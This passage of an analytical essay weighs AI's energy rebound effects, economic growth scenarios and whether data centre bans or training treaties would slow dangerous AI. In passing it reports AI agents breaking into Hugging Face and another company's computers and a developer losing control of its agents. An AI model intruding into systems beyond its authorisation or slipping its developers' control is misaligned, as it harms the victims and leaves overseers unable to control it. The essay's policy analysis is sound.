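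Rebounds of this size would greatly reduce the 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the IEA estimates AI tools could avoid in 2035. A 50 per cent rebound would leave savings of 700 million tonnes, and an 87 per cent rebound would leave only about 180 million, roughly half of what the agency expects data centres to emit that year.

### When cheaper computing uses more electricity

Whether an improvement backfires depends largely on how strongly people respond to a lower price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use. In general:

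new use = old use × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

The table applies this to the company above, assuming that the price of a task halves along with its energy use.

| Elasticity | Tasks a day | Energy used (kWh) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 41% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| About 1.6 | 300 | 150 | 200% |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 300% |

Above an elasticity of 1, use grows faster than energy per task falls, so the total rises.

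But the price of AI doesn't always fall as fast as its energy use, because electricity is a small part of the cost. A chip that costs $30,000 and draws 1,000 watts for four years uses about $3,500 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If engineers halved its power use without making it any faster, the cost of a task would fall by only about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the rebound would also be about 5 per cent. If they instead made the chip twice as fast on the same power, each task would need half as much chip time as well as half as much electricity. Most of AI's efficiency gains come from chips doing more work in the same time, so rebound is a more serious worry for AI than for, say, refrigerators.

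A shortage of power can also cause a full rebound without any change in price. If a data centre can't get a bigger grid connection, its operator can use all the power saved by better cooling to run more chips, and the site still draws as much as the connection allows.

### What customers do when AI gets cheaper

Nobody disputes that AI is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

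These figures are prices, however, which can fall for reasons unrelated to energy. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, and suggest that developers charge a premium until rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also attributes part of the decline to economic forces. In July 2026 the price of Luna fell by 80 per cent, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* credits better low-level code with helping to cut the cost of serving a model by 20 per cent. Other savings may explain the rest of the price cut, or OpenAI may have accepted a smaller profit.

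*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available estimate of how customers respond to changes in AI prices. It uses sales data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Several suppliers often run the same model at different prices, so the study could measure how demand changed when one supplier's price changed from day to day. The elasticity was just above 1, meaning that a 1% price cut went with a rise in use of slightly more than 1%. Some of that response comes from customers switching suppliers, so the market as a whole probably responds less, and the paper finds little scope for Jevons' paradox in the short run. The study couldn't entirely rule out that changes in demand had moved the prices.

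OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a more dramatic case. During a discount on two OpenAI models, use of one rose 5.6-fold and use of the other 13.8-fold, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. But the two models had accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter's marketplace, and rival models lost share as use of these two grew. Much of the increase may have come from customers switching models, which would affect who supplied the computing more than the total amount.

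Customers with fixed budgets would be expected to have an elasticity of about 1. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, imagines a bank that budgets $2 million for AI contract review. If the price falls tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million, since managers are unlikely to ask for more money when a product gets cheaper. If energy use per token fell as fast as the price, the bank's electricity use wouldn't change either. Across the industry, token use also seems to have grown roughly as fast as prices have fallen. Google processed 330 times as many tokens in May 2026 as two years earlier, and its volume grew 6.7-fold in the second of those years, within the range of estimates for how fast prices fall.

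Demand could respond more strongly over several years, because cheap computing changes what people build. When requests cost almost nothing, a programmer can design an agent that makes hundreds of them for one task. Metavert's *Jevons' Paradox* describes a theoretical paper from January 2026 in which this redesign makes demand highly elastic. The paper shows how backfire could happen, but nobody has yet measured the long-run elasticity.

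Customers also spend their savings on better answers. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of models as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed because they had moved to more capable models. According to Dubach, the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year as they get larger and reason for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 uses about ten times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, so a customer who switches from lowest to highest can cancel a tenfold efficiency gain while asking the same number of questions.

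### Two readings of the same history

Before the AI boom, data centres' workload grew much faster than their electricity use. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports a 340 per cent increase in workload and a 20 to 70 per cent increase in energy use, so energy per unit of work fell by 61 to 73 per cent.

These figures are consistent with a severe rebound or none at all. If efficiency gains caused all the extra computing, the formula gives a rebound of about 130 to 210 per cent. But people had many other reasons to move their films, photographs and shopping online. If they would have wanted all that computing anyway, the rebound was zero, and data centres would have used 2.6 to 3.7 times as much electricity without the efficiency gains. The actual rebound was presumably somewhere in between, but the totals can't show where.

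The same problem affects the evidence on AI. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If efficiency had caused all the growth in AI use, the rebound would be about 160 per cent. Efficiency clearly did not cause all of it, because investors were also putting in much more money, and a company with a fast-growing computing budget will use more electricity even if its chips never improve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

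The data therefore show that AI's electricity use didn't fall as efficiency improved, but not that efficiency made it rise. The first finding may be enough for a government planning its power supply.

In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give another reason not to rely on efficiency. They accept that it kept computing's energy use under control for decades, but they expect hardware and cooling to approach physical limits, after which energy use would rise more directly with demand. This concern differs from rebound because the problem would be efficiency gains running out. Software seems far from any such limit if energy per task is still falling tenfold a year.

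### A map of AI scaling without numbers

In *Limits to AI Growth*, Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) of the University of Toronto try to show how investment, efficiency and environmental damage affect one another. They use system dynamics, the method behind *The Limits to Growth*. They draw arrows between factors and mark each one with a plus if the two factors rise together, or a minus if one falls as the other rises. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when interest on savings earns more interest, while a balancing loop counteracts it, as a thermostat does.

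Their main diagram shows six reinforcing loops driving AI's growth. Larger models perform better, good results attract investors, and their money pays for still larger models. Investment and hype feed each other. Hype also makes companies afraid of falling behind, so they invest more, and every impressive result adds to the hype. Money also buys chips and data centres, and more hardware makes larger models possible, which in turn require more hardware. Only one balancing loop counteracts these six. As models get larger, developers gain less by enlarging them further.

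System dynamics researchers call this combination "limits to growth". It produces an S-shaped curve, in which growth is rapid at first and levels off as it nears a limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues name three limits that the industry takes seriously, on performance, data and energy. Environmental damage isn't among them, and it doesn't reduce investment, because developers bear too little of the harm to change their plans. The researchers fear this could turn the S-curve into "overshoot and collapse", in which growth destroys what it depends on, as when a fishing fleet catches so many fish that the stock can't recover.

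The researchers' diagram of rebound shows engineers working harder on efficiency as AI uses more energy and water. Their improvements reduce use directly but also make it possible to build larger models, which use more. To show the scale, the researchers cite a projection for a 2030 training run with 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The projection assumes that training will be 24 times as power-efficient, so the run would need about 200 times as much power, or more than five gigawatts. But a factor of three in that efficiency gain comes from training for three times as long, which lowers the power needed at any moment without saving energy, so the run would use more than 600 times as much energy as Llama's did.

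The diagrams explain clearly how growth could feed on itself, but they have no equations, and their arrows show the direction of each effect but not its strength. The same rebound diagram would fit a rebound of 30 per cent, in which efficiency saves most of the energy expected, and one of 200 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the strength of the effect "needs to be established". Their main diagram also has no arrow for customers' willingness to pay and treats capital as plentiful. If lenders lost confidence in AI, as the Bank of England fears they might, growth could stop well before it reached a physical limit.

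Events since the paper appeared in January 2025 don't yet show which curve AI is on. Growth in new computing capacity has slowed since 2023, which could be the start of the upper part of an S-curve. But 2023 was exceptional, and Epoch AI finds that any slowing is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. By Epoch AI's newer measure, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

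### AI as an engine of consumption

AI could also raise resource use far from any data centre. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which draws on specialists' views of AI's environmental risks, describes several ways this might happen. A company can use the money it saves with AI to expand, and a person can use the time they save for something more energy-intensive, such as a weekend flight. One agricultural expert thought AI could "supercharge" Jevons' paradox on farms. If software lets a farmer grow almonds with less water, for example, almonds become more profitable, and more farmers may plant them. These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them here is expert opinion rather than measurement.

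Advertising particularly concerns degrowth writers. O'Neill and colleagues argue that markets respond to wants rather than needs, and that advertising heavily influences what people want. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising and use AI to predict which advertisements will work on whom. Yet an advertisement that persuades someone to buy one brand of shoes instead of another barely changes total consumption. To raise the total, it has to make people save less, borrow more or work longer hours. Advertising can also raise resource use by shifting spending towards things that use more resources, such as from a concert to a flight. Growing advertising revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI is raising consumption.

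In 2019 ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud and AI tools could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in Texas and New Mexico. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra output from this one contract could emit nearly 8 million tonnes a year, over 4 per cent of the emissions of all the world's data centres.

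The figure was a company's forecast and included some natural gas, which emits less than oil. Some of the oil would have displaced oil from other producers. But a technology company's reported emissions don't include those from oil that its customers extract with its software. Anyone who credits AI with the emissions it helps factories avoid should also count the emissions it helps oil companies produce.

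### How much growth AI might bring

Faster growth of the whole economy, if it happens, will be AI's largest indirect effect. O'Neill and colleagues turned five published views of AI's future into projections of world GDP per person, which has grown by about 2.07 per cent a year since 1950. The lowest growth estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add little more than 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects it to add 7 per cent to world GDP. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which AGI gradually automates all work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year by the end of this decade.

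The last two columns of the table are calculated from those projections. They show how large the economy would be per person in 2050, and how quickly resource use per unit of GDP would have to fall, at each scenario's highest growth rate, to keep total resource use from rising. Population growth would make the required fall slightly faster.

| Scenario | Highest yearly growth | GDP per person in 2050 (2025 = 1) | Yearly fall needed in resource use per unit of GDP |
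|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 2.07% | 1.7 | 2.0% |
| Modest growth | 2.19% | 1.7 | 2.1% |
| Widespread adoption | 2.74%, until 2035 | 1.8 | 2.7% |
| Baseline AGI | 18%, from 2045 | About 15 | 15% |
| Intelligence explosion | 30%, from 2028 | About 490 | 23% |

In the fifth scenario, GDP grows until 2030 and falls to zero in 2031. This scenario is based on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

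In the modest scenario, world GDP per person in 2050 is only about 3 per cent higher than it would be without AI, so AI hardly changes the dispute between degrowth and green growth. In the scenarios with AGI, AI's effect outweighs every other consideration. The environmental case against AI-driven growth therefore depends on AI being very capable. Critics who think AI achieves little can still object to its data centres, but they can't also blame it for explosive growth.

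O'Neill and colleagues point out that the low estimates consider only what models such as GPT-4 could do. Current models are much more capable, so those estimates look too low. But there are constraints besides capability. A hospital that wants to automate its work still has to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and train its staff, and new factories take time to build.

### Whether GDP can grow while resource use falls

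Total resource use is the product of two numbers:

resource use = GDP × resource use per unit of GDP

Economists speak of relative decoupling when resource use grows more slowly than GDP, and of absolute decoupling when resource use falls while GDP grows. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that absolute decoupling could keep up with explosive growth, and cite a 2020 review of the evidence by Helmut Haberl and others. The review covered 835 studies and found that relative decoupling was common and lasting absolute decoupling was rare, although some rich countries had recently achieved absolute decoupling for carbon dioxide.

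An economy can grow while its emissions fall, as Britain's has. Since 1990, Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have fallen by about half, while its economy has grown by more than half. Part of the fall came from importing goods that British factories used to make, but emissions have fallen even when those imports are included.

Emissions can fall while an economy grows, but they may not fall fast enough. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel reported in 2023 that 11 of 36 rich countries had cut their emissions, including those from imports, between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew. At the rates they achieved, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 per cent. Green-growth economists can reply that those years are a poor guide, because solar panels, batteries and electric cars have since become much cheaper.

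That is a good reply about carbon, since a wind farm can replace a coal plant and supply the same electricity. It is less convincing about metals and land. A data centre needs copper whatever its power source, and global material use has roughly tripled since 1970.

At ordinary growth rates, the two sides disagree about whether a decline that has already begun in some countries can speed up and spread. If the economy grew by 18 or 30 per cent a year, resource use per unit of GDP would have to fall by 15 or 23 per cent every year to keep the total steady, and no large economy has sustained a decline close to that. Optimists may answer that an AI capable of producing such growth could also invent ways to do without most materials. That is possible, but it depends on inventions that nobody can yet describe, whereas the mines and power stations needed for such growth would have to be built early.

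### What a resource cap would change

A legal limit on data centres' electricity would affect the loops in different ways:

| Loop or effect | Under a cap on data centre electricity |
|---|---|
| Efficiency makes larger models possible | Savings still go into more computing, but total electricity stays within the cap |
| Results attract investment, which pays for larger models | Growth slows to the pace of efficiency gains |
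| Hype and competition attract investment | Companies still race, and bid against one another for scarce electricity |
| More hardware allows larger models, which need more hardware | Operators may replace chips sooner to get more from each kilowatt-hour |
| New power stations encourage more demand | Extra supply no longer allows data centres to expand |
| Advertising, oil extraction and GDP growth | Little direct effect |

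AI could keep growing under such a cap. At the rate chips are now improving, the compute available from the same electricity would double roughly every two years, even without better software. But replacing chips faster could increase mining and waste, so a government worried about metals would need a separate limit on materials.

To cover advertising, oil and general growth, the cap would have to apply to the whole economy, for example by limiting the total carbon or material that a country may use. A country could adopt such a cap without first settling the argument about decoupling. Resource use would stay within the limit whether GDP kept rising, as green-growth economists expect, or growth slowed or stopped, as degrowth economists expect. But voters who had expected GDP to keep rising might repeal the cap if it didn't.

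## Whether restricting data centres slows dangerous AI

A ban on new data centres limits AI's use of electricity and water fairly directly. Safety advocates instead want it to give people more time before developers build systems that nobody can control. This works only if having fewer data centres leaves frontier developers with less compute, and if having less compute makes their models improve more slowly. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, by Nat Purser of the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls this a "double-bank shot", a billiards shot that has to bounce off two cushions.

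### From less compute to slower progress

Researchers have studied the second bounce more carefully than the first. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the length of software task that an AI agent can complete. In their model, this depends on training compute and on algorithms, and developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Task length and compute have both grown at steady rates since 2019, which gives a simple rule:

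future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length ÷ past growth in compute)

If compute takes twice as long to double, task length does too, so a doubling every seven months becomes one every fourteen. The researchers checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute, and task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. The increase levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

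The rule implies that a lasting slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress considerably. OpenAI's spending forecast implies that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone. If it could, developers might make rapid progress with the chips they already had. Many safety advocates fear this, and a ban on new data centres would do little to prevent it.

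### A simple model of the delay

The world's AI compute doubles about every nine months. If a ban removes part of it, the delay is the time the remainder needs to grow to what the total would have been:

delay = 9 months × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share lost))

With capacity doubling every nine months, losing 10 per cent of it means a delay of 9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 1.4 months, and losing half means a delay of nine months. But companies will build some of the blocked capacity elsewhere, so they will lose less than the full amount blocked.

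| Share of world compute blocked | None built elsewhere | Half built elsewhere | Nine tenths built elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 2 days | 9 hours |
| 10% | 1.4 months | 20 days | 4 days |
| 30% | 4.6 months | 2.1 months | 12 days |
| 50% | 9 months | 3.7 months | 20 days |

A one-year ban can block at most a year's new capacity, which at this rate of growth is about 60 per cent of the year-end total. Suppose the United States would have hosted two thirds of that new capacity, spread evenly over 50 states. A ban in one state would then block 0.8 per cent of the world's compute and delay AI by about three days if none of the blocked capacity were built elsewhere.

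Masley reports a much lower estimate from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who thinks a one-year state ban on data centres would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked ones elsewhere. In the simple model, a delay that short corresponds to losing only 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of the world's compute. Masley doesn't give the rest of Narayanan's assumptions. The two results would agree if the state attracted few data centres, or if most of the blocked ones would have served users instead of training models. For a state with several very large sites, 5 to 10 hours is probably too low.

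Many states acting together could have more effect. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate that 41 per cent of planned American capacity is in states that back a pause. Blocking a year's new capacity in all those states would cause a delay of a little over two months if none of it moved elsewhere, but only about a week if nine tenths of it did.

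The model leaves out several things:

- **Which sites a ban blocks.** Masley thinks frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. Blocking one of them could set back its developer far more than the average suggests, but he knows of no ban that has done so.
- **When the delay begins.** Moratoria will not slow projects already under way, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). A ban therefore has no effect on compute until the blocked sites would have opened.
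- **Independent progress in algorithms.** The model assumes that algorithms slow down along with compute. If they kept getting three times as efficient each year regardless, losing 10 per cent of compute would cost about 19 days instead of 1.4 months.
- **What happens afterwards.** Companies could store new chips during a ban and switch them on when it ends, adding to the hardware overhang.

### Where blocked projects go

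Supporters of a national ban also worry that developers will relocate. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that some respond to local bans by choosing nearby districts with weaker protections. After opposition in Memphis, one project moved across the state line.

Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of concerns about energy and land. Asterisk reports that building in the region continued, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A small country's pause therefore doesn't necessarily stop its region from building. It's unclear how much capacity the pause displaced, because the other three countries would have attracted some of this investment anyway.

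Singapore is a better guide to what would happen in an American state than in the whole country. Asterisk also cites a projection that data centre capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase is equivalent to little more than two sites the size of Amazon's at New Carlisle, so other countries would have to greatly expand their plans to replace American construction.

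Moving also takes time, and delays are expensive. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, how soon a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. Companies will therefore look for the place that can connect them soonest, and each large state that restricts building leaves them fewer choices.

Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that bans hardly mattered while they were confined to Democratic states, because the industry could go to places like Texas. But in August 2026 the governor of Texas froze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state completed an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Developers might get around such a freeze by generating their own power from gas, which would pollute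 the air for people nearby.

Some blocked projects would have been late or never opened anyway. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that power shortages and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoria are. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If companies are planning far more data centres than they can use, a ban will block some sites that investors would have abandoned. And if chips are scarcer than buildings, the chips meant for a blocked site will go to another one, leaving the world's compute unchanged.

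### Getting more from existing sites

Most moratoria leave existing data centres alone, so their operators can still replace old chips with better ones. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves about 1.4-fold a year. If a worldwide ban stopped all new construction and existing sites could draw no more power, compute could still grow about 1.4-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now. Under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, the length of task that AI can do would then double every 19 months instead of every seven. AI progress would slow to a little over a third of its present pace for as long as the ban lasted. Better software could get still more from each chip.

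Developers short of compute also have to choose between training models and serving customers. Masley expects bans to make AI slower, more expensive and less available to the public while training continues. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 19 per cent of its compute to serve customers. It could lose a tenth of its total compute and take all of it from the share that serves customers, without reducing its research.

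MacCarthy and Klaus predict the opposite. They think scarce data centres will make training more expensive and reduce companies' fear of losing customers to a rival's next model, so companies would concentrate on inference, which earns the revenue. They argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and note that spending on Anthropic's largest model, Fable 5, has levelled off at about 11 per cent of revenue from the company's tools.

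Which prediction comes true probably depends on each developer's finances. A developer with plenty of cash that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead will prioritise training. One that has to cover its costs soon will prioritise its customers, whose payments also fund later training. Safety advocates have most to fear from the first kind of company, which is also the least likely to stop training because of a shortage of data centres.

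A ban could even make dangerous training harder to monitor. New York's moratorium applies to data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, which gives companies a reason to build smaller ones. Masley considers it lucky that frontier training needs a few huge campuses that give off a lot of heat. If companies spread training over many smaller buildings, inspectors would have more trouble locating it.

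### From a town's ban to a treaty

In May 2026, the town of Lysander, New York, banned new data centres for six months, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. A developer had proposed a 300-megawatt site there. If AI uses 30 gigawatts worldwide, that site would be 1 per cent of the total. Cancelling it would delay AI by about four days, and moving it elsewhere would cause a much shorter delay.

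Companies can't avoid a national ban by building in another state. Some opponents of a national ban agree that it would slow AI. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, object that "pausing data centers is pausing AI". Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, but he doubts that anything weaker would slow AI much.

Export controls would make it harder for companies to put the same chips in other countries. The moratorium bill in Congress includes such controls, but Asterisk criticises the bill for tying chip sales to American priorities on labour and the environment that other governments may not share. Asterisk also warns that long-lasting controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips.

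A treaty on training, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would apply wherever the chips were housed. The table compares these measures. Its estimates for bans come from the simple model, with the United States hosting two thirds of new capacity, and don't account for chip upgrades at existing sites.

| Measure | Main ways around it | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in one town | Building nearby | Hours to days |
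| One-year ban in an average state | Building in other states | Hours to days |
| One-year national ban | Building abroad, replacing old chips | 3 to 7 months |
| National ban with chip export controls | Replacing old chips, foreign-made chips | Closer to 7 months |
| Treaty on training | Secret training, better algorithms | Potentially as long as the treaty lasts |

A treaty could cause by far the longest delay, but it is also the hardest option to achieve and would require reliable inspection. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on inspection technology. One approach is to let data centres keep serving users while checking that they aren't secretly training models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* finds that nobody seems to have demonstrated a system good enough to slow training substantially,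 so it is unclear whether governments could introduce one quickly.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that a moratorium on data centres "isn't enough". He proposes a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. The new chips would be useless for training even if someone stole or smuggled them.

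Governments would still have to control the chips that already exist. Krueger's analysis suggests that they could locate more than 99.9 per cent of them, but missing even 0.1 per cent of 30 gigawatts would leave 30 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 chips. Gathered in one place, those chips could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about a month even if they were no faster than H100s, though today's largest models would take far longer. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing such a site, and the missing chips would more likely be scattered, so the plan could work without finding every chip, but it would fail if a government helped to hide them.

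*We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for stopping all production of new AI chips, because a data centre is easier to hide than a chip factory. This is true of small data centres, but not of the largest ones. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the chip supply chain. Halting chip production would stop companies from escaping a ban by moving, and would reduce demand for metals.

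Developers can also stop training without changing their buildings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can start or end such a pause much faster than a building ban takes effect.

### What a halt to training would save

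The treaty on frontier training that safety advocates want would benefit the environment only if companies also used fewer chips. AI-focused data centres used about 175 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went to developing frontier models. If the share was 40 per cent, a complete halt would have saved 70 terawatt-hours, about 0.25 per cent of the world's electricity. At data centres' average emissions, that would have avoided about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than 0.1 per cent of emissions from energy. At the American rates of water use for cooling and power generation used earlier, it would also have saved about 300 billion litres of water, roughly a quarter of it at the data centres.

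Growth in inference would soon cancel out the saving. The table shows how long inference would take to bring total electricity use back to 175 terawatt-hours at two growth rates. The first, 25 per cent a year, is the rate that the IEA's projection for 2030 implies. The second, 50 per cent a year, is the rate at which the total electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew in 2025.

| Share used for frontier development | Electricity saved in the first year | Time to return at 25% growth | Time to return at 50% growth |
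|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 TWh | 1 year | 7 months |
| 40% | 70 TWh | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 60% | 105 TWh | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |

Even these figures assume that companies switch off the chips they no longer need for training. Companies would more likely use chips they had already paid for to serve customers, perhaps at lower prices, so the immediate saving could be close to zero. A halt might save more later if investors ordered fewer chips, or if customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving. To ensure a lasting saving, a government would have to limit the number of chips or their electricity use, as well as what companies could train on them.

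## Where the aims of the two camps agree and diverge

A treaty on AI training could satisfy most safety advocates even if data centres used more electricity every year, while a cap on electricity use could still allow a dangerous AI project to continue. Comparing the two camps' beliefs as well as their campaigns helps show how much they share.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as biased decisions, poor working conditions and environmental damage. They had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field, and checked 272 papers themselves. They found that 95.4 per cent did not seriously engage with it. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, and ethics papers were over four times as likely to do so as safety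 papers. Many AI ethics researchers have nothing to do with degrowth, so these figures are only a rough guide to the dispute between degrowth and AI safety, but they suggest that the two camps mostly ignore each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) proposes shared research programmes and venues as a remedy.

### Competition, inevitability and the right to refuse

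Both camps think that companies take risks that fall mostly on other people. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $5 billion by skipping tests and releasing a model six months early, but doing so adds a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the early release is bad for the world overall. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $2 billion and it still comes out $3 billion ahead on average. A company that runs gas turbines beside a neighbourhood makes a similar calculation with smaller numbers.

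The two camps differ over what causes this. Safety advocates think any race is enough to cause it, including one between governments. O'Neill and colleagues blame an economy organised around growth. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, who expects AI to make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system".

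Both camps also deny that companies are bound to build whatever they can. Post-growth researchers reject technological determinism, the idea that technological change is inevitable, and a treaty to stop superintelligence would be pointless if determinism were true. But post-growth researchers also reject productivism, the idea that technological development is always good. Many safety advocates nearly accept productivism except for advanced AI, which some of them hope only to postpone. Masley doubts that another 80 years of progress would fail to produce AGI.

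The two camps partly agree on the public's right to refuse. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for strong public support as well as scientific consensus on safety, and O'Neill and colleagues want citizens' assemblies to take part in decisions that experts now make. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and the public still voted against it, many safety advocates would have lost their main reason for opposing it, whereas a degrowth advocate would regard a community's wish to live without it as reason enough. Both camps would be troubled if voters approved a project that scientists thought unsafe, or a data centre that drained an aquifer.

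### Whether AI is powerful or overhyped

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. They wanted developers to consider the environmental impact first. One experimental search for a better translation model had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 57 average people emit in a year. They also asked whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

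"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" criticized the amount of electricity used to train large language models. It also argued that these models don't understand language and succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating its form. The two claims support each other, because if a bigger model only imitates understanding better, the extra electricity achieves very little.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the article in its letter calling for a pause, and some of the article's writers objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The same year, The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* called ChatGPT "obviously not a path to superintelligence".

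This confidence now looks mistaken. O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that tests AI in ten areas of human thinking. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, and more capable models now exist. In 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computers, and the US government temporarily forced two models off the market. Masley thinks the original criticisms no longer apply to current models. A model that can break into a protected network is dangerous whether or not it "understands" anything.

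Masley describes a divide between people who think AI is dangerous because it is capable and people who think it is dangerous because it is stupid. Both groups can be right, since a model that is good at hacking may still wrongly deny someone a benefit. AI can also be overhyped as an investment without being weak, since a capable model may earn too little to repay its investors.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) makes an environmental argument that doesn't depend on its claim that language models lack understanding. More useful models justify using more electricity, but they don't compensate people in the Maldives for rising seas. Critics who still insist that AI achieves nothing weaken their own case, because that view gives them no reason to expect AI to transform work or concentrate power.

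### Present harms and future ones

Degrowth economists can hardly object to safety advocates' reliance on forecasts, because much of the harm from today's carbon emissions also lies in the future. Hogan and Lepage-Richer make the more reasonable complaint that warnings about extinction take attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. However, nobody has shown that politicians who worry about superintelligence do less about water or air pollution as a result.

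*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for defining the field as the prevention of harm from AI in general. Much of the field's research already applies to present systems, such as work on making models harder to trick and easier to interpret. A broader definition might make the two camps more civil to each other, but a foundation with $10 million to spend would still have to decide whether to buy air monitors for Memphis or fund alignment research.

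The gap in time has also narrowed, since a developer has already lost control of its agents, though without catastrophic results.

### Longtermism

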